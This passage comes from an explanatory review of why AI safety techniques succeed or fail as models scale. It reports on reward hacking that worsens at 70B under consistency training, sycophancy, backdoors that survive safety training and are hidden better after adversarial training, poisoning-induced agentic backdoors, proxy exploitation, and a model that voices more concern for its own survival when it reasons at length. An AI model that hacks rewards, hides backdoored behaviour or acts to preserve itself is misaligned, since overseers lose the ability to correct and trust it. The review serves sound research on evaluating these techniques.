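The same subtraction works for the other faults. These are the results for label generation only:

| | 7–20B: runs that improved | 7–20B: mean effect (points) | 70B: runs that improved | 70B: mean effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 72 of 125 (58%) | −9.1 | 0 of 10 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 67 of 110 (61%) | −1.8 | 10 of 10 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 of 123 (46%) | −0.3 | 9 of 10 | −25.5 |
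| Sycophancy | 30 of 124 (24%) | +4.2 | 4 of 10 | +8.2 |

On the smaller models, the results for reward hacking and emergent misalignment are similar, with 58% and 61% of runs improving. At 70B, every run for one fault improves and every run for the other gets worse, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' results alone.

Part of the 70B models' improvement on emergent misalignment may come from their higher starting rate. Their rate fell by 22.2 points, so it must have started at 22.2% or higher, while the average across all models in the study was 18.0% before consistency training.

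For spurious correlations, the pooled result is 86 improvements in 173 runs (p = 1.0), which Africa and Mani call "genuine neutrality". Separating the runs by method and model size reveals several effects that cancel out when pooled. Label generation did almost nothing on small models but helped in nine of ten runs at 70B. ACT made the problem worse by 9.5 points on average, while BCT reduced it by 13.2. ACT and BCT had only 20 runs each, and neither result is significant when judged by the number of runs that improved. Still, the pooled p-value of 1.0 is not evidence that consistency training is neutral for any particular model.

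Sycophancy got worse in about three quarters of all runs, and here model size did not change the direction of the effect. At 70B, a larger share of runs improved, but the average harm was also greater, so whether scale helps depends on the measure. The difference between base and Instruct models mattered more. At 8B, label generation increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama but changed it by only −0.2 points in the Instruct version.

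Irpan and colleagues had found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to their starting models, which were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts often contained the sycophancy that the training was supposed to remove.

### Two explanations for the reversal

Africa and Mani offer two hypotheses about reward hacking at 70B. The first is that larger models cheat more consistently. A small model may cheat differently from one answer to the next, so training for agreement disrupts the cheating. The same training may reinforce cheating in a large model if it cheats the same way each time.

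Some indirect evidence supports the hypothesis. The training answers produced by 8B and 70B models differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This fits the idea that consistency training entrenches stable faults and weakens unstable ones. But it does not show that reward hacking is more stable at 70B than at 8B, which the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis must also account for the fall in emergent misalignment in every 70B run, since a larger model might equally be expected to carry out that behavior more coherently.

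The second hypothesis is that the scores used to select answers favour skilful cheating in larger models. Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Such selection increases the share of bad answers if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be bad. Drawing more candidates strengthens either effect. If the score is unrelated to badness, selection does not change the share.

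The paper's own data count against this explanation. For diverse decoding on the 70B Instruct model, the share of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten groups of candidate answers sorted by score. Selecting by score can therefore shift the share of bad training answers by at most nine percentage points, although later training might magnify the shift. Three of the five methods also do not choose the best-scoring of several candidates. Multi-view consistency filters answers, self-refinement rewrites them, and self-rewarding adds a score to a single answer. Yet all three made reward hacking worse in both 70B models.

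As a control, Africa and Mani trained four of the smaller models on their own single most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection or comparison. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, close to the label-generation average of 9.1. In small models, then, much of the benefit may come from training on self-written text. Without the same control at 70B, we can't tell whether the harm there comes from consistency training or from any training on self-written text.

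### How much weight the reversal can bear

The p-value of 0.002 for ten failures in ten runs overstates the evidence, because it assumes ten independent results. The runs start from only two faulty models, since each 70B model learned to hack rewards once and all five methods were then applied to the resulting model. If that model's starting rate came out too low, all five effects would look too harmful. The two models are also versions of the same Llama. Even if they counted as two independent results, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.5. The smaller models' runs share starting points in the same way, so their p-values are also too low.

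The training recipe also changed with size. The 70B models trained at a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments per step) and for longer. The appendices are inconsistent about how much longer. For the training that planted reward hacking, one lists 10 passes through the data at 70B and 5 for the smaller models, while another lists 20 and 3. These settings could account for some of the apparent effect of scale.

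Different starting rates may also make the contrast with the smaller models harder to interpret, though they would not make a rise of 23 points harmless. In the answers generated for training, the 70B Instruct model cheated about half the time and the 8B Instruct model about 90% of the time, so the 8B model had much less room to get worse.

Another limitation is that all the faults were planted. A model that learned to cheat from a few hundred examples may respond differently from one that learned to cheat in ordinary training. The reward-hacking test also has only 24 tasks, so 23 points correspond to five or six tasks.

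Still, the effect is large, appears with all five methods, and persists when the comparison stays within one model family. The same five methods reduced two other faults in the same two base models, so the 70B runs did not fail in general. The reversal is a good reason to run more tests at 70B, but it is weak evidence that consistency training generally increases reward hacking in large models.

Africa and Mani treat it with similar caution. They call the 70B results exploratory, report the reversal in the main text and an appendix, and list the smaller number of runs as a limitation. But their abstract, which the institute reproduces on its website, does not mention the reversal, and gives the range of model sizes as 7B to 70B just before the general claim about reward hacking. A reader who stops there would assume that the claim holds across the range.

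Later work has not settled the matter. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Africa co-wrote, tested consistency training on six problems, not including reward hacking, in models of up to 32B parameters. Its main results for sycophancy and jailbreaks are again averages over models of different sizes, from 4B to 27B.

Africa and Mani advise developers to evaluate consistency training at the scale they intend to deploy. They also recommend searching for faults after the training as well as before it, especially when model size changes. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have seen diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points and had no warning that it might increase it at 70B.

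## Judging in advance whether a technique will work on stronger models

Testing a technique at the size a developer will deploy, as Africa and Mani advise, is the most expensive test and usually the last. Long before it, researchers have results from small models and must decide whether to expect the same from larger ones. Extending the trend line is a poor guide, because an effect can shrink, grow or change sign for quite different reasons, and some of them call for nothing more than better settings. Five reasons account for most of the evidence so far:

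- The weaker models had little or nothing to correct.
- The technique needs a skill that weak models lack.
- Researchers tuned its settings at one size.
- The technique rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good behaviour, and a stronger model can satisfy the proxy without the intended change.
- The fault becomes more coherent in stronger models and survives correction.

The list orders the reasons roughly from easiest to hardest to check, and several can apply to the same technique. Nearly all the evidence compares models by size rather than by measured capability, so it tells us about capability only to the extent that the two are correlated.

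### Little or nothing to correct

A technique cannot lower a rate that is already zero. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) encountered this limit in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, when they tested whether simply asking for less biased answers in the prompt makes a model give them. They used eight Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight had been trained with human feedback, a method in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly.

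One of their tests, BBQ, asks questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A bias score of 1 means that all the remaining answers follow the stereotype, and 0 means that they lean neither toward it nor against it. Without the added instruction, the score stayed near 0 in models below 22B and then rose abruptly to about 0.20. At 175B, the instruction cut the score by about 43%, or by about 84% if the model first wrote out how it would avoid bias.

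A plot of the effect alone would suggest that the instruction starts to work at around 22B. On this test the smaller models had no measurable bias to remove, so their results say nothing about whether the instruction would have worked on them. (A score of 0 is not proof of good conduct either, since a model that picked between grandfather and grandson at random would also score 0.)

Differences in starting level can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines how ordinary fine-tuning changes the rate of harmful answers. The rate rose in a 1B Llama, fell in a 4B Qwen, and ended up about where it started in two 8B models. These changes follow no trend with size, but the Qwen result is easy to understand because that model started with a high rate.

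A technique's advantage sometimes shrinks on stronger models because the baseline improves. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds reflections on safety to the text a model reads in pretraining. It had the lowest rate of successful attacks of the approaches compared at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At the related task of recognising unsafe content, models given only the usual safety training after pretraining did worse at every size but improved rapidly as they grew. That improvement would reduce the pretraining method's advantage even if the method stayed just as effective.

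The rate of bad behaviour without the technique shows whether this reason applies. If starting levels explain the pattern, two models of different capability but equal starting rates should show similar effects, and harder prompts that provoke more failures in the strong model should bring the effect back. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead began with versions of three models that lacked their built-in refusals, so that all three had room to improve. However, a model without its original safety training may respond differently from the one a developer would ship.

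### A skill that weak models lack

Ganguli and colleagues' second test helps show whether an instruction fails on small models because they lack the skill to follow it or because they have no bias to correct. In Winogender, the model fills in a pronoun in a sentence about someone in a particular occupation, such as a nurse. The researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so small and large models had the same bias to correct. An instruction to avoid the bias lowered the correlation only in models of 22B parameters or more. Adding written reasoning brought it to roughly zero at 175B.

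Their explanation is that larger models can follow instructions and have learned what words like "stereotyping" mean. Another condition supports the part about instructions. When the prompt instead asked for pronouns in line with employment statistics, the 175B model's pronouns matched those statistics with a correlation close to 1.

The 22B threshold has not held up. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3, at 3.8B, benefited from the instruction and did better on BBQ than every Llama 2 model, including the 70B one. A 1B model gave worse answers with the instruction than without it, and the two smallest models could not answer in the required format.

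Liu and colleagues attribute Phi-3's success to its safety fine-tuning and put the new threshold at 3.8B. That threshold is no more reliable than the old one, because the 1B model that failed and the 3.8B model that succeeded came from different developers. Together, the two studies support the view that the skill matters and that training can supply it at a much smaller size. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, also suggests a minimum size for complex safety behaviour, but finds that the choice of post-training affects a model's safety more than size does.

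The skill is following instructions, not moral judgement. When Liu and colleagues asked for biased answers, the 7B and 70B Llamas became more biased on every task. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. A technique that relies on models following instructions gets stronger as they get better at it, whatever the instruction is.

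The instruction can also overcorrect. In Ganguli and colleagues' third test, the model judged whether a law professor should admit a student, and only the student's race varied. With no instruction, the 175B model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to. Whether this is an improvement depends on the aim, but it is further from equal treatment. In models smaller than 52B, the instruction alone produced no such swing.

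To test whether a technique fails on small models because they lack a skill it needs, researchers can measure that skill separately on every model, for instance with harmless instructions of similar difficulty. If the missing skill is the cause, the technique should work on the models that have the skill, and a small model should start to benefit after extra training in it. If the small model has the skill and still doesn't benefit, something else is causing the failure.

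### Techniques that do better at scale

The main reason to expect a technique to work better on stronger models is that weaker ones lack the skills it requires, and early results on human-feedback training were encouraging. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions helped more as models got larger and did not reduce large models' performance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that such training made small models worse at a wide range of tasks, an effect they call an "alignment tax". Their 13B and 52B models got better at tasks posed without worked examples and did as well as before on tasks posed with them.

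Bai and colleagues remark in a footnote that work on small models alone could lead to false conclusions about large ones. In this case, a laboratory with only small models might have abandoned a method that did not make large models less capable. Bai and colleagues suspect that larger models fine-tune more effectively and lose less of what they had already learned.

Adversarial training adds successful attacks, paired with correct responses, to the training data. Whether it seems likely to work on stronger models can depend heavily on what is measured. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied it mostly on classification tasks, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Larger models were not always harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks on Pythia succeeded almost every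 time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam detection a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with about 124 million.

During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but more compute, because each example takes more to process. The technique therefore looks better with scale to a developer short of examples and worse to one short of compute. When attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attackers gained ground at every model size tested, though by less in larger models.

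Kumar and colleagues report that their method keeps its advantage as models grow. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and their version presents the pairs in order of difficulty. Averaged over three model families, it lowered harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. But the three models in those main experiments all have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the average covers models from different developers and gives almost no evidence about the effect of size.

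### Recursive self-distillation

A skill that helps a safety technique can also make an ordinary training procedure more harmful. Self-distillation takes the answers a model would give with extra context and trains it to give them without that context. Developers use it to improve reasoning and instruction-following. In the recursive form, each updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

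Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, applied recursive self-distillation to models that began by refusing or safely answering all 20 harmful requests in the training set. The extra context was a short, harmless phrase. The models still became steadily more willing to help with harmful requests they had not seen in training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so a routine capability check would not have revealed the problem.

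They then ran the same procedure on six sizes of Qwen3. The 0.6B model became slightly less compliant, but the effect shifted toward greater compliance as size increased. At 32B, compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench, and the harmfulness score on a second benchmark rose by 65. Because the effect changed sign within one model family, a researcher who tried the procedure only at 0.6B would have called it safe.

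Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, so the teacher's answers differ more from the student's and the training signal is stronger. Starting levels must also explain some of the trend, because the small models were more compliant before training and had less room to get worse. On SORRY-Bench, the rise at 32B is no larger than the 66 points at 14B in the main experiment, probably because both models had nearly reached the maximum.

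The figures are also closer to a worst case than to a typical outcome, because for each run the researchers chose the point in training where the model scored highest for harmful compliance on separate validation questions. They also excluded models whose answers had become nonsense. Neither choice explains a difference of more than 60 points between the smallest and the largest model.

Researchers could test the proposed explanation by measuring, before any training, how far the harmless phrase shifts each model's word probabilities. If context sensitivity is the cause, that shift should predict the later damage better than model size does, and it should still predict the damage among models of the same size.

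### Settings tuned at one size

Researchers usually choose a technique's settings, such as the amount of training data or the learning rate, on one model. The technique can then appear to depend on capability when its settings merely suit that model.

The clearest recent example is inoculation midtraining, which O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. It addresses a practical problem: training data often mix qualities a developer wants with faults that nobody managed to filter out. The technique aims to let a model learn the first without the second, in four steps:

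1. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the base model reads documents about AI systems that misbehave only in one specially named context. The name is an invented word with no prior meaning.
2. The model learns to hold a conversation from 200,000 ordinary examples.
3. It trains on 18,447 conversations with risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt that places it in the named context. Some versions of the data also have a harmless feature, such as answers in German.
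4. The researchers test it outside that context, to see whether the harmless feature has carried over and the bad advice has not.

This worked fairly well on a 120B model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. The treated model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a control with the same prompts but no special documents. On tests of broader misconduct, the figures were 17% and 41%. The harmless features mostly carried over.

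O'Brien and colleagues then tried the setup on two other sizes from the same family. At 30B it was not consistently effective. At 550B it significantly reduced broader misconduct but barely changed the rate of risky advice. The technique therefore worked best at the middle size, where they had optimised the amount and type of training documents. Tuning explains this pattern much better than a skill or fault that grows steadily with capability.

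How well the technique works depends partly on the quantity of special documents. A further experiment with the 120B model varied this from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens (word fragments). The smallest quantity had little effect. The best result, 26% risky advice, came from 300 million tokens, the amount used in the main experiment. At 1.8 billion, the rate was back up to 38%. Some of this variation is chance, because the 300-million run was a new repeat of the main one and came out five points higher. Even so, a wrong quantity can undo a good part of the benefit, and nobody knows the right quantity for the 30B or 550B models.

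This still doesn't prove that tuning is the cause. O'Brien and colleagues did not retune at the other sizes. Also, documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well as documents about misconduct at 550B, whereas the content clearly mattered at 120B. A decisive experiment would search for good settings separately at each size, with the same budget and on prompts kept apart from the final test. If the technique then works at 30B, the settings caused the earlier failure, but if it still fails, one of the other reasons becomes more likely.

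Averaging over the three sizes would give a moderate effect that none of them showed. It would also hide that a simpler method, inoculation prompting, may be preferable even at 120B. This method tells the model during training that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice. When O'Brien and colleagues compared the two methods after supervised fine-tuning, inoculation prompting led to less risky advice and about as little broader misconduct.

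### Activation steering across sizes

Activation steering depends even more on settings, so its results across model sizes are mixed. A researcher records a model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as refusals and compliant answers, and takes the average difference. Adding this difference at one layer while the model runs makes it more likely to refuse. The method needs no retraining, but the researcher has to choose the layer and how strongly to add the difference.

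Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tried every layer of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B on multiple-choice questions about refusal. The effect diminished with size, and they describe the decline with a curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y the peak effectiveness:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Almost all of the drop occurs between 7B and 13B, although the step from 13B to 70B is a fivefold increase in size. The curve also has three free parameters and was fitted to only three models, so it would have matched almost any three results, and the match doesn't establish a general law.

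Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models do more computation after the point of intervention, which outweighs its effect. They also mention that these chat models already refused nearly as much as they could after human-feedback training, which would leave little room for an increase. The intervention may also have been too weak for the largest model, and they list stronger interventions among the next things to try.

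Two papers offer some support for that last possibility. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that, when Llama models were steered, the 8B model's text lost coherence much faster than the 70B model's. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, found that models of 7B to 14B stayed coherent while 3B models often did not. If large models tolerate stronger steering, a comparison at equal strength is biased against them. It would be fairer to steer each model as strongly as possible without reducing its general ability.

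Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) came close to such a comparison in *PRISM*. They steered models away from harmful tool calls, which are harmful commands to outside software, such as one to filter out job applicants from poor districts. For each model, they chose which layer to steer and how strongly, allowing only strengths that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by at most five percentage points in validation. Harmful calls fell by 7.65 points in Ministral 14B and by 35.15 points in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the two models come from different developers, and the Llama reduction ranged from about 12 to 39 points depending on which of three AI judges assessed it.

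No usable setting was found for Qwen3.5 27B, because none of its 340 validation responses contained a call of the kind the technique was meant to reduce. The technique's measured effect on this model is therefore zero by construction in the final results. A reader who averaged the three models would count a model with nothing to correct as a failure of the technique.

Smaller Pythia models show the opposite trend to the one Ali and colleagues reported. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts how many of 23 concepts steering could influence. The number rises from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, levelling off from 2.8 billion. These are general concepts, not safety faults. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applies one fixed setting of a related defence to fine-tuned versions of two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety improved by 1.3 points and general ability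 rose slightly. On Qwen3.5 27B, safety improved by 5.6 points and general ability fell by 2.5. The models differ in both size and developer, so either could explain the larger gain.

These results suggest that steering helps much less than ordinary training, but they don't support a general claim that steering fades as models grow. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three steering methods, using the same amount of data for each. DPO cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41.1% to 2.7%, while the best steering method cut it to 30.8%. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, however, the rate for the DPO models rose to 43.6%. All these figures are averages over 1.5B, 8B and 14B models, so readers have to check the appendix to see whether the gap between DPO and steering widens or narrows with size.

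### A proxy that stronger models can satisfy

Human-feedback training rewards a high score from a preference model, which predicts the answer people would choose, rather than good behaviour itself. To test how far that score can be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They then trained the assistant against one model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training exceeded the independent one, so part of the apparent progress was not real.

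Larger preference models were harder to exploit in this way. The assistant's capability relative to the scorer may therefore matter more than its capability alone. A developer who trains ever stronger models against the same scorer should expect more exploitation than one who improves both. However, when Bai and colleagues used 52B preference models throughout, assistants of various sizes gave similar results, so their experiment does not show that stronger assistants exploit a scorer more.

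Sycophancy is the classic suspected failure of using human preferences as a training proxy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views, and that human-feedback training did not remove this tendency. Models without such training also showed it, so the increase with size cannot be attributed to the proxy alone.

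The measured outcome can also be a proxy. The study by Bonás and colleagues centers on how a model can decline a request in words and still issue the harmful command in the same response. A technique that rewards polite refusals could therefore improve the text without changing the action. This matters more for capable models because people give them more tools.

Of the five reasons, this one has the most plausible mechanism but the least direct evidence from size comparisons. Researchers can detect it by tracking two measures, the one that the technique rewards and one that played no part in training. If a stronger model exploits the proxy, its rewarded score improves at least as much as a weak model's, while the independent measure lags or gets worse. If the technique just doesn't affect the model, neither measure changes much. A second preference model trained on held-back comparisons,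 as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, is an easy version of this check, although it shares any bias common to all the human judgements.

### A fault that becomes more coherent

The most worrying possibility is that faults are harder to remove from stronger models. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, a fault called a backdoor, and then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors outlasted supervised fine-tuning, human-feedback training and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to hide the fault better. Hubinger and colleagues found the backdoors most persistent in their largest models.

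A more recent experiment with much smaller models gives similar evidence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch with a planted fault, then gave them all the same clean post-training. Afterwards, the fault appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6B parameters, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B.

The steep trend could mean that larger models are harder to correct, or that they learned the fault better in the first place. At 4B the rate hardly moved over three stages of post-training (92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%), so the later stages did not reduce it. They weren't designed to, since the training data contained no examples of this fault. A prompt also counts as a failure if any of 32 attempts fails, which makes the rates higher than a user would experience in a single try.

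These findings seem to conflict with those of Howe and colleagues, who found that larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. Both results could hold if larger models learn the fault and the remedy more precisely. A remedy that covers the fault would then work better on larger models, while one that misses the fault would leave it in place. This explanation fits the published results, but no study has tested it directly. Also, all the evidence that faults persist comes from faults that researchers planted.

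If coherence protects a fault, the technique should remove less of it in models that show it more consistently, even among models of the same size and with the same overall rate of bad behaviour. The other reasons do not predict this. The rates must be equal because a model that misbehaves 90% of the time is bound to look more consistent than one that does so half the time. Researchers can measure consistency before applying the technique by asking each model the same question many times and in several wordings, and recording how often the fault takes the same form. Africa and Mani's first explanation for their 70B reversal still lacks this measurement.

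### Questions to ask of a new technique

Researchers can answer most of the following questions using only the technique's documentation and some outputs that the study's models produced without the technique, before paying for any large runs.

1. How often does each model misbehave without the technique? If a model is near 0%, either find prompts that provoke more failures or accept that it cannot show a benefit. If it is near 100%, it cannot show much harm.
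2. What does a model have to be able to do for the technique to work? Following an instruction, judging its own answer and reasoning about a rule are all skills that one can test on harmless tasks.
3. Could the same skill make a side effect worse? Techniques that train a model on its own outputs deserve this question in particular.
4. On which model did the developers choose the settings, and how many did they try? A technique with one tuned size and no budget for retuning at others is not ready for a comparison across sizes.
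5. What exactly does the technique reward, and could a model raise that score and keep the fault? If so, the study needs an outcome that the technique never trained on.
6. Does everything the technique relies on grow along with the model? A fixed scorer or a fixed set of examples may suit a 7B model and fall short at 70B.
7. How consistently does each model show the fault, and did it arise naturally or did researchers plant it?
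8. What happens to general ability at each size? A cost in small models may disappear in large ones, and a technique that wrecks a small model's abilities may only seem to have cured it.
9. Which result at the next size up would count against the favoured explanation? If no result would, the explanation offers no guidance about stronger models.

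## Choosing which model sizes to test

A study can show that a technique's effect depends on model size only if it tests models both smaller and larger than the size at which the effect changes. Many studies cover a narrow range, such as 7B to 14B. In a range that narrow, chance variation can hide a real trend, and a trend that does appear may reverse at sizes just outside the range.

Whether a trend appears can depend on the range of models tested. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared two published sets of models on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions. Accuracy showed no trend in the set with a narrow range of pretraining losses, but a trend emerged in the set with a wider range. They also sorted 46 tasks by how performance changed as pretraining loss improved, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%).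 On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much to interpret or showed no trend at all.

Trends can differ between studies even on the same task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the trend changed direction in one set of models and rose steadily in the other, though the two studies also differed in details such as the number of answer choices. All of these are tests of general ability, and there is no obvious reason to expect bad behaviour to change more regularly with scale.

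### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known warning against extrapolation came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered cash for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Researchers call this trend inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions in two rounds, of which eleven won third prizes of up to $5,000. No task won a higher prize, partly because many of those with a clear trend did not show that the failure would matter much in practice.

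The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not tailor tasks to them. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks weren't trick questions.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes. The table's last column shows the trend a later study found in Google's PaLM, a larger family of models.

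| Proposed cause | Example of the failure | Tasks and their later trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorised text outweighs the instructions | Asked to give a famous quotation a new ending, the model writes the old one | Redefine and Prompt Injection: still worse with size. Memo Trap and Resisting Correction: U-shaped |
| Unwanted imitation of patterns in the training data | The model fails to infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" | Modus Tollens: U-shaped |
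| Distractor: an easier task resembles the real one | Asked what a beagle is *not*, the model answers "dog" | Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown: still worse with size. NeQA and Sig Figs: U-shaped |
| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | After examples in which every wise bet won, the model approves a foolish bet because it won | Hindsight Neglect: U-shaped. Repetitive Algebra: better with size |

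On NeQA, a set of negated questions, small models did about as well as random guessing. Many larger models did worse than guessing once their training compute passed about 10²² operations, because they had become good enough to answer the original question and answered as if the "not" weren't there.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models of 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it was U-shaped, falling and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout.

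Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore the distractor. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The proposed causes did not predict which tasks would recover, since half the tasks in each of the strong-prior and distractor groups did.

Despite the recovery, PaLM 540B was still no better than the smallest model on several of the U-shaped tasks. The curves also rest on only four model sizes, and the 1B model was trained on just 40 billion tokens, so its results may partly reflect how little training it had. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt, all four of the tasks on which larger models had kept doing worse became U-shaped or flat.

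GPT-4 has since done well on one of those four tasks, Into the Unknown, without such help, according to McKenzie and colleagues. In this task, a model must choose which new fact would help explain a situation, and every PaLM model scored below chance. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, and the improvement may come from other changes in training.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did in the contest's Prompt Injection task, where the model must ignore an instruction hidden in its input. A researcher who had stopped at medium-sized models would have reported that the problem was going away.

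### Longer reasoning and the current trends

Developers now scale up reasoning as well as model size. Many current models reason step by step before they answer, and users can often choose for how long. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one of them, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning.

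OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 both stayed fairly stable on this task when the researchers varied the reasoning budget. But when R1 chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% among the answers with the shortest reasoning to 30% among those with the longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may also reason for longer when it is already failing to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning under both procedures.

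The old Prize tasks showed little inverse scaling with longer reasoning. Tasks on which larger models do worse therefore don't necessarily make models do worse when they reason longer, and the reverse is probably also true. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned at length. A safety study that compares model sizes should either keep the reasoning budget the same across sizes or vary it deliberately at every size.

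Inverse scaling also appears in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models from 0.5B to 405B parameters on 1,485 problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models of up to 10B did better than models of 70B or more, by 28.4 percentage points on average. Hakim attributes this to long-winded answers. In a follow-up with seven models, an instruction to be brief raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 points and cut the gap from 44.2 to 14.8 points.

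These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Hakim chose the 115 problems for the same gap he reports. With so many problems, small models will lead on some by luck. Large models would probably also improve somewhat on their worst problems under any new prompt. Still, prompting for brevity put the large models ahead on two of the five benchmarks, so a trend with size can depend on whether the prompt suits one size better than another.

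Published trends for safety faults differ in direction, so a researcher can't use the trend for one fault to predict another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists the trends by type of fault. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic and more vulnerable to poisoned training data, but better at judging how likely they are to be right. Results for jailbreaks are mixed, with one comparison finding no relation to size within model families from 7B to 70B. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five sizes.

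### Sudden jumps and how researchers score answers

Some trends change abruptly with model size rather than gradually. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. If a bad behaviour emerges in the same way, tests on small models will miss it.

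In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps can be a mirage. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they held that all-or-nothing metrics make performance appear to jump, while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, that the model must get all ten right to score, and that errors are independent. If the chance of getting each part right is p, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰:

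| Chance of getting each part right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with all ten parts right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

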